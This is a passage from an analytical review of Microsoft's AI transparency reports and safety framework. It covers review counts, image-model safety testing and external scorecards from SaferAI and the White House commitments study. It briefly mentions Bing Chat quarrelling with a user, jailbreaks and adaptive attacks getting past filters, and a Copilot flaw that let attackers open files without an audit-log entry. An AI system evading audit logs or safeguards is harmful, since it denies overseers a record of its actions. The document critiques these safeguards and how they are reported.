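| Sensitive Uses cases | 77 per cent of the 2024 cases involved generative AI | More than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026; over 1,900 since 2019 | No, because the measures differ |
| Generative AI reviews | More than 1,300 in 2024 | Nearly 2,500 from July 2025 to June 2026 | Roughly, but the procedure changed |
| Staff who completed the ethics course, which covers responsible AI | 99 per cent by 22 January 2025 | 99 per cent | Yes |
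| Optional learning sessions | 7 sessions with 6,798 attendees in 2024 | More than 45 sessions with over 4,000 attendees since January 2026 | No, because the programmes differ |
| Product documentation | Transparency Notes for products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot | 20 application and platform cards since January 2026 | No, because the cards use new templates |
| Products certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | At least nine | Yes |

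The number of generative AI reviews nearly doubled, to about ten every working day. The simplest explanation is that Microsoft is releasing more AI. The increase doesn't show that the reviews became stricter, and each one may now involve less expert attention. In 2024, teams went over their plans with experts before deployment. By 2026, according to Microsoft, staff answered a few factual questions and a tool automatically sent them the requirements for their level of risk, with new quality checks on the results. This is a sensible way to handle ten cases a day, but it means that cases from 2024 and 2026 aren't directly comparable.

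The unit is also unclear, because the 2026 edition variously describes the 2,500 as "releases", "features or products" and cases that teams submitted for guidance. A product with four new features could count once or four times. Neither edition's annual total covers January to June 2025, the months in which Microsoft published the framework and began to apply it.

Subtracting the latest year's Sensitive Uses submissions from the total leaves about 1,450 between 2019 and mid-2025, or roughly 230 a year. The latest year's figure is about twice that average. In 2025 Microsoft reported the share of cases that involved generative AI, but a year later it reported the share that involved agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user) or similar autonomy, which was more than 30 per cent. Since most agents use generative AI, the two shares overlap and can't show a trend.

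The industry figures are also hard to compare across years. In 2024 the reviewers received more cases from health and life sciences than from any other field. In 2026 Microsoft gave a health figure only for the custom systems it builds for particular customers. Those systems made up nearly 30 per cent of all cases, and health accounted for nearly 21 per cent of them. That is about 28 cases, excluding health products Microsoft built for the public, such as Copilot Health.

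The 99 per cent completion rate for training can hardly rise, and it doesn't measure what people learned. It would be more useful to know how many product teams met all the requirements of the Responsible AI Standard on time. Microsoft probably has this information, because according to the 2025 edition, it gave its teams a dashboard in September 2024 that tracks completion of the requirements.

### One case study: MAI-Image

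Microsoft launched the image generator MAI-Image-1 in autumn 2025 and, in spring 2026, its successor MAI-Image-2, which it built into Bing Image Creator. The case study in the 2026 report covers both models from training to release.

The developers concentrated on three risks: explicit violence, nudity and harm to children. They first filtered such material out of the training data, so that the models would be less able to depict it in detail. They then tested MAI-Image-1 in five steps:

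1. They ran the model without any filters. It produced some harmful images, especially in response to jailbreaks.
2. They turned on classifiers that check both the user's prompt and the finished image.
3. They tried Microsoft's own adversarial prompts against the filtered model, and added detectors for the borderline images that got through.
4. They ran a public benchmark, on which the improved filters blocked more images.
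5. They reviewed child safety separately. The model could draw children when nobody had asked for them, for example in a picture of people on a trampoline. The developers made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless images.

After that launch, Microsoft AI built a platform for larger-scale safety testing and used it to test MAI-Image-2. Reviewers also looked at more than 2,000 of the new model's images by hand. They found "a very small number" that were potentially harmful, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy, and rated the overall risk as low. Other teams then added filters on Foundry and in Bing Image Creator, where automated judges check the finished images.

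This is a useful account of the method. Testing the model without filters shows what the filters have to catch, which a test of the finished product could miss. The trampoline example also shows a trade-off Microsoft faced and how it resolved it.

But the case study gives almost no results. It omits the number of prompts the developers used, the share of harmful images that got through before and after each change, the number of harmless requests the stricter filter now refuses, and the name of the public benchmark. Without these details, nobody outside Microsoft can compare MAI-Image-2 with another company's image generator.

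The sample of 2,000 images, the one figure given, is small for a product that anyone can use. Even if the reviewers had found no harmful images, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1,500 in a million. The images came from private benchmarking, so the rate could be quite different among users trying to get around the filters.

The list of risks is also short. It leaves out stereotypes, fake pictures of real people, and the imitation of living artists, which Microsoft's ethics and society team had warned about. Microsoft knows about the risk of fake pictures because, according to the 2025 edition, it instructed its image tools to refuse to depict candidates in the 2024 elections by name. It may well have tested MAI-Image for all three risks, but the case study doesn't show whether it did.

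### What Microsoft leaves out

The most important missing figure is the number of releases that reviewers refused, delayed or changed, because 450 reviews that stopped 20 products would be evidence of a very different process from 450 that stopped none. Every product in the case studies on release decisions went ahead, though the reviews led to changes in some of them first. For example, Smart Impression drafts the summary section of a radiology report. To meet the reviewers' requirements, Microsoft left it off by default and required a radiologist to sign off each draft.

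Numerical test results have become rarer in the reports. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft reported that repeated rounds of safety training reduced harmful content from the Phi-3 models by 75 per cent on average. It also tested whether a Phi-4 model that accepts speech would guess sensitive facts about the speaker, such as personality or country of origin. The model did so in 27 per cent of the test prompts, but in only 0.4 per cent when instructed not to. From such figures, readers can see how common the problem is and how much the solution depends on an instruction that a developer who downloads the model can leave out.

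The release case studies in the 2026 edition contain no such failure rates. Microsoft does give figures for the benefits of its products, such as 55 per cent faster completion of certain coding tasks with GitHub Copilot and a 20 per cent increase in the cases its human resources staff handle. It also published detailed safety results for MAI-Thinking-1 in the model's technical report, so it is evidently not opposed in principle to publishing safety figures.

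A reported figure can also fail to measure the main risk. By the end of Smart Impression's public preview, radiologists were accepting half of its drafts unchanged. The reviewers' main concern was that a draft might not match the radiologist's findings, and a tired radiologist could accept such a draft. The product team measured these mismatches, but the case study in Microsoft's 2025 edition gives only the acceptance rates.

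The transparency reports also lack ratings under the framework, although they would be the obvious place to collect the risk classifications that Microsoft promised to publish. In the 2026 edition, Microsoft doesn't state whether the framework applied to MAI-Thinking-1. A half-page table could give each model's status, such as "out of scope", "screened only" or "medium for cyberattacks".

Microsoft's claims about incidents are harder to assess. It wrote in 2025 that every AI incident in 2024 involved malicious use, and that none came from a malfunction or from ordinary use. It didn't say how many incidents there were or what counted as one. Under a narrow definition, Microsoft might have treated a quarrel like Bing Chat's with a user over *Avatar* as a fault to fix rather than an incident.

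The 2026 edition is better on this subject. Microsoft reports that its Security Response Center received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Information disclosure was the largest group of genuine problems, at 21.3 per cent of cases, followed by "AI-derived harm" at 13 per cent. In about 40 per cent of cases, Microsoft either decided that the report didn't describe a vulnerability or safety harm, or couldn't reproduce the problem. Microsoft warns that the data is noisy and shows only general patterns.

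The chart does not show severity, although Microsoft has published a scale for rating it. The roughly 80 cases of AI-derived harm could therefore be mostly offensive replies or mostly dangerous instructions. This matters for the framework because chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were among the most common subjects of the submissions. Microsoft doesn't disclose how many submissions concerned these risks, which products they involved, or whether any answer gave meaningful uplift.

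Microsoft describes one incident more fully. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log, which companies rely on to see who opened what. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw to harm customers, and fixed it. The reports need more disclosures like this, though even here Microsoft doesn't say how long the flaw existed or how many customers it could have affected.

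### Evidence that the company selects

Despite these omissions, the reports are good evidence that Microsoft has a working review process, since thousands of employees take part in it and could contradict an invented account. The reports also describe tests of other companies' models, which the framework hardly covers. According to Microsoft, when it added speech to Copilot in 2024, internal and external red teams attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o both on its own and inside the product. Those tests concerned risks such as imitating a person's voice, but the case study mentions no test of whether the model would help with weapons.

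Readers can also compare the reports from year to year to check whether Microsoft carried out its plans. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft said it planned to start publishing information about the content it uses to train general-purpose models, and it has since done so for at least two models. In the same edition, it promised customers scorecards with more detailed safety measurements, but the 2026 edition doesn't mention them.

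The main objection to the reports is that Microsoft chooses what to include and can choose differently each year. In 2025 Microsoft counted 30 responsible AI tools with more than 155 features, but the next edition gives no such total. That figure is minor, but a company could also drop a more important one in the year it got worse. Selection is an even bigger problem for case studies, because four successful reviews are weak evidence about the other 446. Microsoft could answer much of this objection by committing to a fixed set of figures and letting an outsider pick some of the cases.

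The ISO 42001 certificates provide some outside evidence, because an independent auditor checks whether the company has a proper system for managing AI risks and applies it to the certified products. The certificates don't show how often a product gives harmful answers or whether a particular release was wise.

Microsoft has reasonable grounds for withholding some results. It found in 2024 that attackers exploit differences between products' safety systems, so publishing failure rates by product could help them find the weakest one. The measurements can also be misleading. These are good reasons to keep successful attacks secret and to publish failure rates with their method and margin of error. They don't apply to the number of delayed releases or severe incidents, which wouldn't help an attacker and require only counting. Details of some refusals might reveal a customer's plans, but a yearly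 total would not.

Microsoft's filing under the Hiroshima reporting framework, run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), is a partial check on what Microsoft chooses to report, because every participant answers the same questions. Asked whether it uses risk measurements and "with what caveats", Microsoft replied that valid ways to evaluate generative AI are still at an early stage, and that benchmarks cover fewer languages than the models do. This answer is more direct than most of what Microsoft wrote about its measurements in the 2025 edition two months later.

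Microsoft still wrote the answers, and it reused several passages almost word for word in the 2025 edition, so agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation. Companies can also answer the questions by describing their practices without giving results. Microsoft answered only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks.

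The OECD released a second version of the reporting framework in May 2026, with new questions about agents. More than 50 organisations have pledged to use it. Microsoft contributed to the group that wrote it. It makes sense to consult companies because they know which questions they can answer, but they have little reason to propose questions they would rather avoid.

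## How outsiders have judged the framework

SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, gave the 2025 version of Microsoft's framework 18 per cent, the median for the 12 companies it graded. In a study of the July 2023 White House commitments, researchers from three American universities placed Microsoft among the top six of 16 companies. Both groups graded published documents and did not check whether Microsoft follows its framework.

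### The promise to publish

Microsoft published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six organisations that made the same promise but had not yet published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR adds that listing a document does not mean endorsing it.

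METR (2025) also included Microsoft in the March edition of its comparison of twelve developers' policies. The comparison, which METR has since updated, describes what the policies have in common and doesn't score them.

### SaferAI's grades

SaferAI scored AI companies' safety frameworks, including Microsoft's, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). The paper uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into four areas that each count for a quarter of the total score. Its quotations from Microsoft match the February 2025 version of the framework, so the grades don't cover the 2026 revision.

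| Area | What the graders looked for | Microsoft (%) | Median (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and accounts of how harm could happen | 7 | 16 | 7–32 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The most risk the company will accept, and thresholds to match | 13 | 17 | 5–28 |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 28 | 21 | 5–41 |
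| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what the company discloses | 25 | 20 | 7–49 |
| Overall | | 18 | 18 | 8–34 |

Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere came last. Microsoft tied with Amazon for sixth place, two points behind Google DeepMind. Microsoft had the third-best mark for risk treatment and the fourth-best for governance, but tied with Cohere and Naver for the worst on risk identification.

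The marks are low for everyone partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, which they call aspirational. Airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. But Microsoft could have tripled its score, to 54 per cent, by copying the best text from the other frameworks on every criterion.

### How Microsoft got 7 per cent for risk identification

For each criterion, the graders gave a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0, one that gives limited information gets 25, and one that covers it decently but with important gaps gets 50. Phrases such as "may consider" lower the mark. One researcher graded the first three areas and another graded governance, then two more reviewed all the marks.

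Microsoft's mark for risk identification has three parts:

- **Known risks (40 per cent of the area).** Microsoft got 25 for coverage because it tracked weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy but not manipulation or loss of control. It got 0 for explaining the omissions. The average is 12.5.
- **Unknown risks (20 per cent).** Microsoft got 0 because it described no process for discovering new kinds of danger before release. No company got more than 10.
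- **Risk modelling (40 per cent).** Microsoft got 5. It published no account of how a model could lead to a disaster, but earned a little credit for ranking risks by severity and likelihood and for taking outside advice on which capabilities to track.

The mark for the whole area is therefore:

(0.4 × 12.5) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.4 × 5) = 7

Meta covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks, yet it got 23 per cent. The difference is that Meta explained how it builds threat scenarios and published some of them. In one, an AI system breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. Outsiders can learn much more about what Meta is trying to prevent from this scenario than they can about Microsoft's aims from the phrase "highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks".

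The graders were not entirely consistent about Microsoft. They list "no indication of risk modelling" among its weaknesses, but they also describe its capability thresholds as "grounded in risk modelling". The second description is partly right. Microsoft's levels distinguish between experts, people with a general technical education and unskilled attackers, so someone at the company had evidently thought about who might misuse a model, though Microsoft didn't publish that thinking.

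### Where Microsoft did well

Microsoft got the highest mark of any company on three criteria: describing its governance structure (90), assigning responsibility for risks (75) and internal audit (50). It also did well on several others:

- It got 75 for elicitation because it wants testers to match the resources of a realistic attacker. Only OpenAI did better, and five companies got 0.
- It got 75 for the frequency of its evaluations, behind Anthropic and Naver.
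- It got 75 for the precision of its security measures, behind only Amazon, which describes its own over nearly three pages.
- It got 75 for letting employees report concerns anonymously and protecting them from retaliation.
- It tied with Anthropic for the best mark, 50, on accounting for improvements made to a model after training.

Of these marks, the ones for elicitation and later improvements matter most for safety, because weak testing can make a dangerous model look harmless. The mark for assigning responsibility seems generous. Microsoft assigns decisions to its "Executive Officers" but doesn't name them and lets them delegate. To meet the graders' minimum requirement, a company only had to designate responsible executives.

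Microsoft rates a model a second time after adding safeguards. It scored 25 for this, and no company scored higher on that criterion. The graders gave credit for the retest but also wanted Microsoft to show, before a model becomes dangerous, that the planned safeguards would be good enough.

The compute trigger of 10^26 FLOP added little or nothing to Microsoft's score, because none of the 65 criteria directly assesses how a company decides which models its framework covers. This is a serious omission, since a company could write excellent rules for testing and security, score highly, and then apply those rules to hardly any models. The grades also can't reflect the gap in the 2025 text that exempted models from the deeper assessment if they only matched the frontier.

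### Vague thresholds

Stelling and colleagues scored Microsoft 25 on describing its capability thresholds in words and 10 on quantifying them. They wanted to know what counts as "meaningful" uplift, which benchmarks Microsoft uses and what scores would cause concern.

Microsoft had defended qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. The graders replied that a company can start with a cautious numerical threshold and replace it when better tests appear, and that its decisions will be less arbitrary in the meantime.

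One of the thresholds set by Magic, a smaller AI developer, is numerical. It covers any model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. This is easier to argue about than "meaningful uplift" but still hard to measure, because testers would need a good estimate of what such an attack costs now. Magic scored only 25 for its numbers, though that was the joint highest mark.

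The graders were harsher about safeguards. Microsoft got 10 for specifying what its protections against misuse have to achieve, because its 2025 text gives only two outcomes: a model can go ahead under the ordinary rules, or it needs further review and mitigations. No company had set a measurable target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent. Microsoft AI's results for MAI-Thinking-1 show that more than a quarter of adaptive attacks succeeded, but without a target in the framework, an assessor can't use it to judge whether that would be too many for a model with a high risk rating.

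The graders gave Microsoft's promise to pause a 25 because they found its trigger vague. That criticism is fair, but the score is odd next to xAI's 50. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which the graders themselves call heavily hedged, while Microsoft wrote that it will pause. A 50 would have raised Microsoft's overall score by 0.8 points, nearly half the gap between it and Google DeepMind, so small differences in rank mean very little.

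### No stated limit on risk

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues say it should ideally combine how bad an event would be with how likely it is. One of their examples is a less than 1 per cent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage.

Microsoft scored 7 per cent on this part of the assessment, and Meta scored highest with 22 per cent. Microsoft got its few points because its framework at least aims to prevent threats to national security and large-scale threats to public safety. Some competitors were more specific about severity. xAI set its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But neither stated what probability of such an event would be unacceptable.

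There are two good arguments for publishing a limit on acceptable risk. Without one, a company decides how much risk to accept when it chooses its safeguards, possibly just before a launch. A published limit also lets outsiders notice if the company later relaxes it.

The argument against requiring exact probabilities is that nobody can reliably calculate the yearly chance that a particular model will help someone start an epidemic. Such events have no long record to learn from, as plane crashes do, and a precise figure could make a guess look like a measurement. This is a good reason not to demand exact probabilities yet, but it isn't a reason for Microsoft not to state how many deaths or how much damage it considers intolerable.

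The omission also affects release decisions. Microsoft's executives can approve a model whose remaining risk is rated low or medium if its benefits outweigh that risk. Without a stated limit, a large enough expected benefit could justify any risk that assessors rated medium.

Stelling and colleagues also worry that when companies such as Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic measure risk against what competitors have released, each new model can make the next one look acceptable. The same concern applies to Microsoft, which compares the help a model gives with the help available from existing tools. In reply, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Microsoft belongs, has noted that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

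### Few outside checks

Microsoft's marks for outside involvement were among its lowest. It got 0 for having outsiders review its evaluation methods, 10 for having them repeat its evaluations and 10 for external audits. Like the eleven other companies, it got 0 for promising to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 for external audits because it promised one every year. It came third overall. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which Stelling and colleagues disclose. They also publish the quotations and reasoning behind every mark so that readers can check for favouritism. Even without favouritism, a company that takes SaferAI's advice is likely to do well on SaferAI's criteria.

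Anthropic scored 75 for promising that outsiders would check about once a year whether it had followed its procedures. The review would cover only that, not whether a release was wise. A similar review of Microsoft would show whether any of its models has ever gone through the deeper capability assessment, which is still unknown. An auditor could confirm this without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

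SaferAI has no criterion for whether an outsider can stop a release, so a company could get full marks and still leave every decision to its own executives. Microsoft called that arrangement insufficient when it asked for licensing in 2023.

### How the 2026 revision might score

Microsoft lost points for leaving out two capabilities, which it has since added. The table uses SaferAI's weights to estimate how this and other changes would affect its score. The new marks are guesses, guided where possible by other companies' marks.

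| Change in 2026 | Criterion | Old mark | Possible new mark | Effect on the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and harmful manipulation added | Coverage of known risks | 25 | 75, as for Google DeepMind | +2.5 points |
| Scenarios, attackers and bottlenecks described | Method for risk modelling | 0 | 50, as for Meta | +1.4 points |
| No risk levels for the added capabilities | Thresholds described for all risks | 25 | 10 | −0.3 points |
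| Deeper assessment no longer repeated every six months | Evaluation frequency | 75 | 50 | −0.3 points |

Together these changes would raise Microsoft's score by about three points, to 21 or 22 per cent. Most of the gain would come from adding two capabilities to a list. On these guesses, naming them would add more than seven times as many points as Microsoft would lose for failing to set risk levels for them. For safety, setting the levels surely matters more, because naming a capability without them doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

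The revision also includes a change log, which Stelling and colleagues recommend. They found that xAI and Google DeepMind weakened some of their commitments without a clear explanation. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Microsoft's log would make it easier to compare versions, although it doesn't list every change.

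### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded companies on what they had done rather than what they planned to do. They divided the eight commitments of July 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company uses outside red teams or reports its models' limitations. A company scored a point for each "yes" supported by its own public documents.

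The average across the 16 companies was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent. Microsoft was among the top six, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, which each scored at least 60 per cent, or 18 of the 30 points.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, scoring 17 per cent on average. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Microsoft did not, so it must have met at least one of the three requirements: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

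These results are closer to a measure of conduct than SaferAI's, but they have three limits as a judgement on Microsoft.

Wang and colleagues collected evidence only up to the end of 2024, less than six weeks before Microsoft published its framework, so their study covers the older programme.

They also used only what companies published about themselves and excluded leaks and press reports, so the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India could not have counted against Microsoft. They chose this rule partly for fairness, since each company controls what it discloses, but it favours companies that write a lot about their good work.

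Finally, a yes-or-no mark can leave out a lot. One question is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. Neither answer describes Microsoft well, because it closed its ethics and society team in 2023 while, by its own account, employing more people on responsible AI elsewhere.

The commitments themselves made grading difficult. The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, whereas the version other companies signed in September covered models more powerful than a company's own best one. Under the July wording, the commitments would not apply to a small Phi model released by Microsoft. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, tailored to a company's role as a developer or deployer. They also suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done to meet each commitment, whereas Microsoft published its first transparency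 report after ten months.

### Marks for documents and marks for conduct

SaferAI ignored everything except the frameworks, because a model card or research paper may describe something that a company did only once. For Microsoft, this leaves out much of its governance:

- It got 0 for having a risk committee of managers, although its Responsible AI Council meets every quarter.
- It got 0 for having a central risk team, although the Office of Responsible AI does similar work.
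- It got 10 for oversight by a board committee, although the company reports regularly to one.

If each of these had earned 75 and the other companies' marks had stayed the same, Microsoft would have scored about 22 per cent and moved up to fourth place. A mark of 75 might be too generous, since outsiders don't know how much time the council or the board committee spends on frontier models. But Microsoft could have earned at least some of these points by describing in the framework what those bodies do under it.

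The scores can also be too high, because they credit promises whether or not a company keeps them. xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, yet it got 75 for reporting its risks to the public, the same score as Microsoft. Microsoft's own 75 depends on promises such as publishing each model's risk classification, and it would be no lower if Microsoft never published one. A cautious company that keeps its few promises can therefore score below a company that makes many and breaks them.

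Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They argue that a low score is still informative because companies ought to make these commitments publicly, even if their private practice is better. This is reasonable for rules that protect the public.

The choice of criteria can also change how companies rank. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers practices outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators, also rated Google DeepMind higher. A broader assessment of Microsoft could credit the company for its red teaming and transparency reports. It could also mark the company down for the Bing Chat launch and the stolen signing key.

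California's law gives companies a reason to accept lower marks, because they can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Until regulators or courts settle that, a company's lawyers will probably prefer vague wording such as "as appropriate" to a specific number.

According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft's 2026 transparency report described the lack of consistent measurement as a major gap in the sector, because nobody can properly assess progress if every organisation measures it differently. That is a good argument for shared tests of models, but Microsoft's 2025 framework didn't name the benchmarks in its first screen, so other companies could not have run the same ones.
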